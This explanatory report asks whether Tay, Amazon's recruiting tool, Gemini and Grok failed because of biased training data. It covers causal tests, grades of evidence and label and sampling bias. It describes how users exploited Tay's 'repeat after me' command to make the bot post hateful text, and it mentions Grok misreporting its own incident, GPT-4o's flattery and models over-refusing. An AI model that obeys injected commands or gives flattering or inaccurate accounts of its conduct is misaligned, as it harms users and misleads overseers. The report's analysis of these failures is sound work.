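# Were withdrawn AI systems biased by their training data? Tay, Amazon's recruiting tool, Gemini, Grok and the causes of their failures

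## What it means to say that an AI system failed because of its training data

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns its behaviour, such as labelled photographs, past decisions about job applicants, or billions of sentences from the web. Examples produced by people can contain their prejudices, and a system that fits those examples closely will reproduce the prejudices. Since 2016 several companies have shut down, paused or scrapped AI systems after racist, sexist or historically false output. Writers on technology have often explained these withdrawals by saying that the system failed because it learned a prejudice already present in its human-produced training data. This report calls that explanation the inherited-bias account.

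Four cases come up most often. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release in March 2016 because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". In 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and refused requests for pictures of white people. Google apologised and paused the feature. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted praise of Hitler in July 2025 after an update, and xAI removed posts.

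Accounts of these failures tend to treat them alike. An opinion article, Worldcrunch's *AI learns everything it knows from us*, discusses Amazon's tool alongside Tay and reports some researchers' view that AI makes such mistakes because people taught it to. The Next Web's *AIs are being trained on racist data and it's starting to show* also mentions Tay. The trade publication SecurityWeek calls Google's image generator a good example of systems that amplify biases in their training data. For hiring software, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls biased training data the "most commonly cited mechanism" and Amazon's tool the widely cited example. Judging these claims about causes requires knowing where in the making of a system a fault can arise.

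### Stages of building a system

A machine-learning system contains a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Before training, people choose the data and the target, which is what the model has to predict. The target is often a stand-in for something nobody can measure directly. For example, a developer who wants to predict which applicants would do the job well may have only the marks that earlier recruiters gave. Research has identified several ways that prejudice or error enters at this stage, through wrong targets, too few examples from some groups, and the attitudes expressed in large bodies of text.

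Chatbots go through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. It picks up attitudes along with grammar and facts, because the text it learns to predict includes what bigots have written. A simple program that scores résumés may not have this stage.

In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using examples of good answers and ratings from people or other models. These ratings are also training data, so a failure they cause can correctly be blamed on training data even when the model hasn't inherited any prejudice from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two ways this can happen: users may reward answers that agree with them over correct ones, and approval of refusals may lead a model to refuse harmless requests.

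After training, the operator adds instructions and software to the model. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every user's messages. Editing it changes the model's behaviour immediately without changing its weights. In September 2024, for example, Anthropic added a line to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's system prompt telling it never to describe events after its training cutoff as unverified or as rumours. The software may also filter answers, call other programs, or rewrite a user's request before the model receives it.

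The last influence on a system's behavior is what its users type. In most chatbots, a user's message affects only the conversation in which it occurs, but some systems keep learning after release, so users' messages become training data. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, lists "Twitter users' input" in its entry for Tay, *Incident 6*, under the data that systems "used or were trained on". That field uses "data" to cover both prejudice absorbed from a large body of human writing and a campaign by hostile users on a particular afternoon.

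*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) lists more than forty possible sources of bias across six stages of a research project, starting with the literature review. The American standards institute NIST also counts the habits of the people and institutions around a system as a source of bias. For the withdrawn systems, a coarser division into data and target, pretraining, post-training, prompt and software, and user input is enough, because the public evidence rarely supports a finer one.

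### Trigger, enabling condition and withdrawal

People commonly give training data as the single explanation for three separate things: why the bad output appeared when it did, what made the system capable of it, and why the developer withdrew the system.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between the first two in a similar way. Their framework borrows from aviation accident investigation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes. System factors, such as training data or a badly written system prompt, make a system prone to failure, and contextual factors, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, trigger the failure. They classify factors mainly by whether they belong to the system or to the circumstances of its use, and they acknowledge that the distinction is sometimes unclear.

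For dated events like these withdrawals, it is more useful to sort causes by time. A trigger is the change or event without which the bad output would not have appeared when it did. An enabling condition is a standing feature of the system that the trigger needed to have its effect. A new system prompt, which Ezell and colleagues class as a system factor, can also be a trigger. They cite a case from May 2025 in which, according to a company statement, a change to Grok's system prompt led the chatbot to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

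Some failures have no trigger of this sort. A résumé scorer, for example, can rank women lower from its first day, before anyone notices the fault. The inherited-bias account is most plausible for systems like that.

A company's decision to withdraw a system needs its own explanation, because it can depend on publicity, law, cost and the prospects of a repair. Similar output can therefore lead to different decisions. Fortune's *Unmasking A.I.'s Bias Problem* (2018) recounts that Tay's successor, Zo, called the Koran "very violent" and described Windows as spyware, but Microsoft adjusted Zo and kept it running. A withdrawal is thus weak evidence about where the fault lay. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, separates the location of a bias from responsibility for it, and points out that finding the bias in a dataset does little to show whether the people who gathered the data acted irresponsibly.

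### A test for causes

People usually check whether one thing caused another by asking what would have happened without the first. The philosopher David Lewis gave this idea its best-known form in 1973, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. If two distinct events, *c* and *e*, both occurred, then *e* causally depends on *c* if and only if *e* would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. The imagined case without *c* matches actual history until about the moment of *c* and otherwise differs from it as little as possible.

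Lewis later added a version for chance processes, in which *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the probability of *e* would have been much lower than it actually was. This version is needed for chatbots because most of them choose their words partly at random. The same question can bring a foul answer on one try and a decent one on the next, so a single reply proves little either way, and one has to compare how often foul answers occur with and without the suspected cause.

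To apply the test to an AI system, an investigator changes one stage, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the failure goes away or becomes much rarer. Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot on a model whose weights never change, with a system prompt that asks for polite answers about books. On Monday evening the staff add a line telling the model to be blunt and not to avoid offensive opinions, and on Tuesday customers receive hateful remarks about an ethnic group. An engineer runs 1,000 stored questions through the model twice, once with each prompt. The model gives 2 hateful replies with the old prompt and 140 with the new one. The added line is therefore a cause of the failure, and it is also the trigger if nothing else changed on Monday evening.

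Now suppose that the engineer can get hold of a second model, identical in its making except that the developer had removed hateful passages from the pretraining text. The same questions under both prompts might give these results, all of them invented:

| Hateful replies per 1,000 questions | Old system prompt | New system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model with hateful text in its training data | 2 | 140 |
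| Model without it | 1 | 6 |

Under the new prompt, removing the hateful text from the training data cuts the number of hateful replies from 140 to 6. The training text therefore passes the same test as the prompt, and it is also a cause of what happened on Tuesday. It is not the trigger, because the model had been trained on the same text during all the months when only 2 in 1,000 replies were hateful, so the text cannot explain why the number rose when it did.

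The table also shows why it is a mistake to ask what share of such a failure was "due to the data". Restoring the old prompt removes 138 of the 140 replies, and removing the hateful text removes 134. These add up to 272, nearly twice the actual number of replies, because most of the replies depended on both factors and are counted twice.

Which of them to call *the* cause is an old puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* lists among its open questions how causes differ from "mere background conditions", if they differ at all. In practice, the choice depends on a person's purpose. The bookshop wants its chatbot back by lunchtime, so it will restore the prompt. Someone worried about the next careless prompt, or about every other business using the same model, has more reason to care about the training text.

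The test can miss causes when more than one was sufficient to produce the failure, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. If the new prompt and a crowd of hostile customers would each have produced the hateful replies alone, removing either one leaves the failure in place, and a tester who changes one thing at a time will wrongly conclude that neither was a cause. Testers can avoid this error by removing possible causes both singly and together, but this requires many runs for a chatbot with five stages.

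The same reasoning applies when two faults both come from data, because they can still need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates women as less suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes, because the model is trained to predict ratings that people assigned, and the new records carry the same kind of ratings. Suresh and Guttag conclude that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to be much help in solving any of them.

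### Grades of evidence

Outsiders can rarely run such a test on a withdrawn system. Ezell and colleagues list what an investigator would need: records of inputs and outputs, the prompts in force at the time, a log of changes to each version, and in serious cases access to the very version that failed. Companies keep most of this to themselves. What the public has is evidence of four grades:

- Shown by experiment: someone changed one stage, held the others fixed and measured the difference.
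- Stated by the developer: the company publicly named a cause.
- Reported by unnamed insiders: journalists passed on what people close to the project told them.
- Inferred by commentators: outsiders reasoned from the output and from what they knew of similar systems.

Each causal claim has its own grade, so claims about the same case can have different grades. For example, the developer may have stated what the trigger was, while the enabling condition is only a commentator's guess.

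Experiments come first because they apply the test directly, though many use a different model from the one that failed. Such an experiment shows that a mechanism can operate, but we can only infer whether it did so in the withdrawn system.

Developers have the best access but also a stake in the answer, since a prank by outsiders or one employee's edit is less embarrassing than a flaw in the product. Ezell and colleagues note that companies have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Developers may also be unable to identify the cause despite their access. When OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company wrote only that several changes that had each looked beneficial "may have played a part" in combination.

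The public account of Amazon's tool rests on one news report that relied on unnamed insiders. Such sources may disclose what a press office would not, but readers cannot check how closely they were involved in the work. Later accounts tend to leave out this qualification, although repeating the story adds no evidence for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for example, presents the tool's history as settled fact, including the judgment that the data was accurate and faithfully recorded an unjust world.

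Most causal claims about AI failures are inferences by commentators. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, most of them with only basic details. Pittaras and McGregor set out to classify that database by technical cause in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), but they concede that outsiders seldom know the exact causes. Their annotators therefore mark each label "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were only "potential". That figure includes labels for what a system was meant to do, which is nearly always known, so the proportion for causes alone is probably higher. They also found an average of almost four technical causes per incident, whereas the common account gives one.

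This kind of inference can blame the data only because no other evidence is available. Ezell and colleagues cite a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, which the database's method attributed to "distributional bias" based on public reports. They argue that fuller records could identify a more precise cause, such as instructions to human raters that skewed the feedback.

A chatbot's explanation of its own failure is no better evidence of the cause than a commentator's. When The Independent asked Grok why it had called itself "MechaHitler", its first reply was that it had not used the phrase. After the newspaper supplied an article about the incident, Grok's answer blamed "unfiltered internet sources like 4chan", a message board known for extremist posts. This is a short version of the inherited-bias account, and it came from a model that had just got the basic facts of the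 episode wrong.

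## Tay, 2016: hostile users, a repeat function and learning after release

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it the slang of a 19-year-old girl. Tay could tell jokes, play simple games and caption photographs. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about sixteen hours later because of its tweets.

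Tay could produce an offensive tweet in at least three ways. It could repeat a user's words on command, reuse what users had written to it since its release, or draw on text that Microsoft had supplied beforehand. The inherited-bias account is true only of tweets that came from the supplied text, because repeating words on command involves no learning, and messages sent after the release were not in the data Tay was released with.

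### What Tay was made from

Microsoft gave few details of how Tay worked. According to Hobson, a blogger who described the company's web page about Tay, the chatbot drew mainly on public data that the team had anonymised, modelled, cleaned and filtered. Staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote further material. On launch day Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

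Tay's underlying technology came from XiaoIce, a chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014. Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016) describes both bots as able to store conversations, search them for exchanges that resembled a new message, and rank the possible answers. Someone who asked Tay about the weather might therefore get a reply that a stranger had once given to the same question. Wired's *It's Your Fault Microsoft's Teen AI Turned Into Such a Jerk* (2016) reports that AI researchers who spoke to the press thought Microsoft had probably also trained neural networks, which can compose new sentences. The difference matters for bias because a program that retrieves old sentences can post a bigoted one without having formed any general association between a group and an insult.

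Fixed rules could apparently override both methods. Users pressed Tay to support Gamergate, an online campaign that had harassed women in the video-game industry. Tay later answered questions about the campaign with almost identical replies, condemning it and calling all genders equal. The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016) cited these replies as a sign that Microsoft's staff had stepped in.

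### Sixteen hours on Twitter

TechCabal reported from Nigeria, in *Microsoft created an AI bot and the internet gave it a crash* (2016), that Tay sent its first tweet at 1:14 p.m. If that is Lagos time, it was 8:14 a.m. in New York.

Russell Thomas, then a doctoral candidate in computational social science, reconstructed the next hours on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Users of the message board 4chan opened a thread about Tay at 11:00. They sent Tay abuse more or less at random, which Thomas found did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user accidentally discovered that the command "repeat after me" made Tay post whatever the user typed next. Five minutes later, someone posted instructions for using the command on 4chan.

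Some of the best-known tweets came later that evening. Rivas, Chelsi and colleagues (2020), in *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues*, print four of them with dates and times. Those times fit Tay's launch and shutdown only if they come from a clock twelve hours ahead of New York. Converted to New York time, they give this sequence:

| New York time, 23 March | Content of the tweet |
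|---|---|
| 8:32 am | Humans are "super cool" |
| 8:59 pm | Tay is a nice person and just hates everybody |
| 11:41 pm | Hatred of feminists, who should all die |
| 11:45 pm | Hitler was right, and hatred of Jews |

Rivas and colleagues write that Tay went from the first of these tweets to the second "in minutes", but the times they give are almost twelve and a half hours apart. Thomas does not give a time zone, but the three hateful tweets came after the instructions appeared on 4chan whether he used New York or California time. That order fits the view that the repeat command set off the worst of the abuse, though it doesn't show that users dictated these particular tweets.

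Tay signed off just past midnight with a message that humans needed sleep. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, it had posted over 96,000 tweets by then, or about a hundred a minute. Microsoft was deleting the worst of them by the next morning.

Tay came back online on 30 March. It repeatedly tweeted that users were too fast and should take a rest, and Rivas and colleagues report that this complaint appeared in more than 200,000 news feeds. Microsoft told the broadcaster CNBC that it had put Tay online inadvertently during testing, according to Fortune (2016). Tay's profile then became private, and Microsoft had not released Tay again when Rivas and colleagues wrote their paper.

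### The repeat command

*Repeat After Me* (2016), a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes the four steps of Tay's repeat command. A user tweeted "repeat after me", Tay agreed to do its best, the user typed a sentence, and Tay posted the same sentence under its own name. The user could then screenshot only Tay's last post, so that the sentence looked like Tay's opinion.

Tweets that users dictated through the repeat function are not evidence of what was in Tay's training data. A user could have dictated praise of Hitler to Tay whatever data Microsoft had trained it on.

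The evidence that the repeat command existed and worked this way is stronger than the evidence for any other mechanism in the case. When users changed the sentence they dictated, Tay's tweet changed with it, and anyone could check this by reading the thread above the tweet.

Nobody outside Microsoft knows why Tay had the command. Thomas thought that engineers had put it in for testing and forgotten to take it out. He went further in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016) and inferred that the command was left over from ALICE, a free library of chatbot rules from around 2001. The evidence for this is weak. Thomas found rules for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this" in a copy of the library, but the response to "repeat after me", the command that Tay obeyed, was a request to stop playing word games. When he tried both commands on a public version of ALICE,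 "repeat this" returned his words, but "repeat after me" returned only three dots.

There seems to be no published count of how many of the offensive tweets users dictated. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched Tay's tweets and concluded that "many" of the nastiest were copies. In other press coverage that Thomas collected, The Guardian said that Tay was only repeating users "in most cases", while Business Insider wrote "in some — but not all — instances". The strongest claim comes from flyingpenguin, whose author reports analysing tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the cause was "almost always dictation". The post gives no figures or method, and the author calls the sample of tweets he shared on Twitter small and non-random. Mathur, Stavrakas and Singh (2016), in *Intelligence analysis of Tay Twitter bot*, used statistical tools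 to study the tweets to and from Tay, but their aim was to score the bot's intelligence, and their abstract gives no number of repeats.

Screenshots can't establish what share of Tay's offensive tweets were dictated, because the people who took them chose what to keep. Trolls had a reason to crop out the command, and reporters had a reason to look for offensive tweets that nobody had dictated. Tay posted about 96,000 tweets, so even if only one in a thousand had been both offensive and undictated, there would still have been 96, more than enough to supply every newspaper article about Tay. The claim that most of the offensive tweets were dictated is therefore an inference by commentators, though a plausible one.

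### Replies that nobody dictated

The clearest sign that Tay did more than copy users is an exchange about the comedian Ricky Gervais. During an unremarkable conversation, a user asked Tay whether Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." The Guardian highlighted the tweet, and The Washington Post cited it as a terrible response that Tay had not repeated on command. Thomas, who had been arguing that the repeat command explained the worst tweets, found a stored copy of the thread and agreed that it did not explain this one.

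The reply shows that Tay could bring up Hitler without anyone dictating the words, but not where the words came from or how often Tay produced such replies. The words might have come from the public data that Microsoft had collected, from something another user had written that day, or from a joke with a blank for a name. Thomas thought the sentence was typical of a program trained on a large body of text, which had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached them to the wrong man. He imagined that the same program, if asked whether Gervais was a Christian, would say that Gervais had learned religion from Jesus, the inventor of Christianity. On this reading, Tay had learned which words tend to occur together, and its reply was closer to nonsense than to prejudice.

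The Verge found tweets that users had not dictated and that are easier to call prejudiced. When users mentioned the former athlete Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, Tay once called her a hero and another time denied that she was "a real woman". It called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also tweeted "i love feminism now", all within fifteen hours. These contradictions fit a program drawing on remarks by many people who disagreed with one another better than one that had absorbed a single hostile attitude. They do not show whether those people wrote their remarks before or after the launch.

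Smerity's *TayAndYou* makes the main case that Tay's replies came from posts people had written before its release. Smerity showed that one seemingly witty reply duplicated a tweet from a month earlier. He argued that many of the other replies that attracted attention, for their wit or their offensiveness, would also turn out to be near-copies of older posts, and concluded that Tay was "toxic before it ever made contact with the Internet". Machine-learning researchers call it overfitting when a program reproduces its training examples instead of learning something general from them.

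A match with a month-old tweet is good evidence that Tay sometimes posted old text more or less whole. Somebody could have retyped the same joke to Tay on launch day, but that is less likely. However, Smerity's example is a witty reply, not a hateful one. To show that the hateful tweets also came from older posts, someone would have to match them one by one, and Smerity only predicts what that search would find. Smerity also had to guess what kind of model Tay used. Microsoft's statement that it had filtered the data counts somewhat against older posts as the source of the hateful tweets, but the company did not say what it had filtered for.

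The inherited-bias account therefore has some support in Tay's case. Tay probably reproduced text from its original data, and some of that text may have been bigoted, although this last point is an inference by commentators.

At least one of Tay's notorious posts could have occurred without bigoted data or a user dictating the words. Rivas and colleagues list a photograph of a Nazi leader that Tay captioned "swag alert", a slang compliment. Smerity explains that Tay had a small number of stock phrases for faces in pictures, so a user could get an offensive result by choosing the picture. The harmless phrase became offensive because Tay either could not recognise who was in the photograph or had no rule about what to do if it did.

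### Learning from users after release

In the most familiar account, Twitter's users taught Tay to be racist. Microsoft had encouraged this account by advertising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" and by writing, in its first statement after the failure, that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) objected to the word "learning", but agreed that Microsoft had designed the system to take in text from its conversations with users.

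Tay could have learned from conversations in two ways. It could remember what a person told it and use this in later replies to that person, or it could add the person's words to a common store and use them in replies to everybody. Microsoft promised that the experience would become "more personalized for you", which requires only personal memory. The claim that trolls corrupted Tay for everyone depends on a common store. Wired's source for the existence of such a store was Dennis Mortensen, the head of a company that made a scheduling assistant, who thought that Microsoft was feeding new data and whole conversations back into the system. Mortensen had not worked on Tay and was reasoning from what he knew of XiaoIce.

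If Tay kept users' messages in a common store, a distinctive phrase typed by one troll should have appeared later in replies to people who had never used it. Thomas first wrote that the dictated sentences entered Tay's language system, where it could reuse and remix them. He withdrew the claim in an update to the same post, because he had looked for cases in which Tay used the inserted text again and could find none.

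Thomas's failure to find reused text is only weak evidence against a common store, because he searched by hand through a small part of a very large output and Microsoft was deleting tweets. Smerity thought it "entirely possible" that Tay did not learn from users at all after its release.

The mechanism does occur in other chatbots. Thomas quotes a developer who wrote on the forum Hacker News that his bot had turned "casually racist" a day or two after he activated it. He checked the logs and traced the bot's hateful remarks about Asians to one vitriolic user. Nobody has published logs of this kind for Tay. Later accounts, including those of Rivas and colleagues, Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page* and PromptRiskDB, still treat it as established that users corrupted Tay's training data.

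Tay's developer states that Tay took in users' text. Commentators have inferred that this text then appeared in offensive replies to other people, but the one person known to have looked for examples found none.

### The attack and the missing safeguards

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, gave the company's fullest account in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He apologised for the tweets and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. He wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", studied how varied groups of users interacted with Tay, and stress-tested it, but admitted a "critical oversight" in preparing for this specific attack.

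Much of the public evidence supports him. Gizmodo found numerous 4chan threads about trolling Tay, and Thomas's timeline shows users passing on a working method within five minutes of its discovery. "Vulnerability" is a fair word for a command that lets any stranger post under a company's name. Hostile users also meet the test for a trigger of the dictated tweets, because Tay would not have posted those sentences without them.

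"Coordinated" is less accurate. The users shared a target and a trick, but they had found the trick by accident after hours of unplanned abuse. Lee did not identify the vulnerability, as The Washington Post pointed out, so readers could not tell whether he meant the repeat command, learning from users, or both. An earlier statement to eWeek, reported in *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, had referred to abuse of Tay's "commenting skills", which is no clearer. An attack also does not explain the reply about Gervais, which came up in an ordinary conversation.

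Critics answered that Microsoft should have expected hostile users. After another user's prompt led Tay to insult the game developer Zoe Quinn, a frequent target of Gamergate, she wrote that designers who do not ask how their product "could be used to hurt someone" have failed. An article from the Future of Life Institute criticized commentators for blaming trolls instead of blaming the designers for failing to make Tay troll-proof. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, wrote that Microsoft "certainly should have known better" because the established state of the art was higher, but credited the company for owning its mistake.

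Critics of Microsoft are most convincing when they name a safeguard it could have used. Wired asked why the company had not filtered subjects such as Hitler. It also noted that no human approved Tay's tweets, whereas people made the final decisions for M, an assistant Facebook had released the previous August. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* cites sources at Microsoft who said that Tay had some filters for vulgarity but no safeguards against malicious users. Tay's replies about Gamergate show that Microsoft could make it give a safe answer on a chosen subject, but the company had not done so for the Holocaust.

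Rivas and colleagues also cite the choice of platform as a factor. Twitter's chief executive had conceded in 2015 that the company dealt badly with abuse, and they suggest that Tay might have succeeded on a better-moderated site for programmers. Such a site might have had fewer trolls, but the repeat command would have worked there too.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about causes. Hostile users triggered the dictated tweets, which the unguarded repeat command made possible. Removing either the users or the command would have prevented these tweets, but Microsoft controlled only the command.

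### The comparison with XiaoIce

Lee also pointed to XiaoIce, whose success in China Microsoft had hoped to repeat. Figures for its use vary. Fortune reported 15 million people on the social network Weibo, and Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. Rivas and colleagues count only 40 million conversations, without any major issues. Some of the press called XiaoIce the "nicer" or "kinder" bot, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*.

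Tay and XiaoIce shared their technology, so the comparison is evidence against the idea that any bot of this design will soon turn racist. It also suggests that the hostile American public made the difference, but the bots differed in other ways too. XiaoIce worked in another language and so drew on different text, and it ran on platforms where the Chinese state restricts what people may post.

Those restrictions could have protected XiaoIce by deterring users from feeding it forbidden opinions, by removing such opinions from the text it drew on, or by giving Microsoft a reason to filter its replies more strictly. If the protection came from cleaner source text, the comparison would support Smerity's explanation of Tay's failure and not Lee's. People who told XiaoIce about a broken heart also had less reason to publish its replies than trolls had to publish Tay's, so offensive replies may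 have been less likely to reach the press.

The comparison with XiaoIce is weakest for the repeat command, the best-documented of the mechanisms. Unless XiaoIce also had such a command, the comparison cannot show that Chinese users were less inclined to abuse one. In its public account of Tay's failure, Microsoft did not say whether XiaoIce had one.

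## Label bias, sampling bias and pretraining-text bias, as research separated them from 2016 to 2019

Hostile users and a repeat command explain some of Tay's worst tweets, so the case is weak evidence of what training data can do when nobody attacks a system. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers studied three ways that data alone can bias a system. Label bias is an error in the target that a model learns to predict. Sampling bias arises when the training examples include too few people from a group, or differ from the people the system will judge. Pretraining-text bias consists of the associations and attitudes that a language model picks up from the text it is pretrained on. In Suresh and Guttag's examples, a smile detector had sampling bias and a hiring model had label bias.

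### Label bias

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "hired" or "rejected" on an old job application. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* defines label bias as using a biased stand-in for what a model would ideally predict.

Let X be the features of a person that the model can see, Y the true quality that matters to the user, and L the recorded label. An employer wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X would do the job well. A model trained on old decisions estimates P(L = 1 | X), the probability that recruiters would have given such an applicant a good mark. The two are related in this way:

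P(L = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X) × P(L = 1 | Y = 1, X) + P(Y = 0 | X) × P(L = 1 | Y = 0, X)

If recruiters always recognised good applicants and never approved bad ones, the right-hand side would reduce to P(Y = 1 | X), and the label would be a perfect stand-in for applicant quality. If they overlook good applicants from one group more often than from another, the model learns that difference as if it were a difference in quality.

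Suppose a company has applications from 900 men and 100 women, and half of each group is qualified. Its recruiters marked 80 per cent of the qualified men and 40 per cent of the qualified women as hires, and no unqualified applicants. The records therefore contain 360 hires among the men and 20 among the women. A model that can tell the two groups apart learns a hiring rate of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for men and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for women, although the share who are qualified is 0.50 in both groups.

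More records of the same kind do not help. With 90,000 men and 10,000 women, the model would still estimate 0.40 for men and 0.20 for women, but with less uncertainty. The company also can't detect the fault from the records, because it would see 20 hires among 100 women whether 50 were qualified and the recruiters overlooked 30 of them, or only 20 were qualified and the recruiters found them all. Telling these situations apart requires a measure of quality that does not come from the recruiters.

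Deleting the applicant's gender can leave most of the difference in place, because a model can use the many other clues in résumés, such as the names of colleges and clubs. If the model had no clue to gender, it would give every applicant the overall rate of 380 in 1,000, or 0.38, and the disadvantage would vanish.

Some common tests of fairness also miss label bias. Calibration, for example, requires that people with the same score have the same rate of good outcomes in every group. A tester who has only the recruiters' marks will find that 20 per cent of the women who scored 0.20 were marked as hires, and 40 per cent of the men who scored 0.40, so the model passes. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that neither calibration nor a related test called equalised odds explicitly forbids a model from preserving an existing bias.

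The remedy for label bias is a better label. The company could ask several people to rate a sample of old applications with the names removed and train the model on those ratings, though the model would be only as fair as the new raters. Commentators often suppose that Amazon's recruiting tool had label bias.

### Health costs as a label for health need

The best demonstration of label bias in a deployed system comes from medicine. American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one algorithm's inputs, target and scores from a large academic hospital, along with the patients' later health records, a level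 of access that outside researchers rarely get.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

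The algorithm predicted costs with little racial bias. Black patients at the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

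The records in this case were correct, since the hospitals had spent those sums. The algorithm could disadvantage Black patients without anyone recording unfair judgments about them, as the imaginary recruiters had about women. A search of the claims for prejudiced entries to delete would have found none.

To test whether the choice of label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients and changed only what each model had to predict. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent:

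| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. Because the experiment changed only the label, it demonstrated a cause, which is the highest grade of evidence.

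The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the existing inputs and training process but changed the label to an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

According to the study's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who receive extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This figure, the study's best known, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill there. The simulation used records of how ill the patients turned out to be, which a working algorithm has to predict. None of the three new models put nearly as many Black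 patients in its top group.

The study also examined actual enrolment decisions. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments but corrected the algorithm only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. The figure would have been 18.3 per cent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if they had picked those with the worst predicted health. The data come from one hospital, and the study did not measure how much missing the programme harmed patients.

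Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. If Black patients see doctors less often for the same illness, the new label will still undercount their needs. A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, tested a metric called AEquity on the same problem and reports that it could identify the least biased of these three outcomes from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients. Such a metric can help a developer choose only among recorded outcomes.

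### Sampling bias

Sampling bias can occur even if every label is correct. The data have sampling bias if the distribution of features and true qualities in the training examples, P_train(X, Y), differs from the distribution among the people the system will judge, P_use(X, Y), in a way that matters for the prediction. They also have it if a group has too few examples for the model to learn about it reliably.

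If the recruiters had judged all of the same 900 men and 100 women correctly, the expected estimate would be 0.50 for both groups. If the applicants are a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of a rate p estimated from n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.017 for the men and 0.05 for the women, three times as large because there are one-ninth as many women. About 95 per cent of such samples would give an estimate between roughly 0.47 and 0.53 for men, and between roughly 0.40 and 0.60 for women.

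An unreliable but unbiased estimate overrates women as often as it underrates them. If several companies trained models on small samples of women and all the models underrated women, faulty labels would be a better explanation than chance.

A small group can also lose systematically, because training usually minimises the average error over all examples. Suppose the model can adopt only one of two rules:

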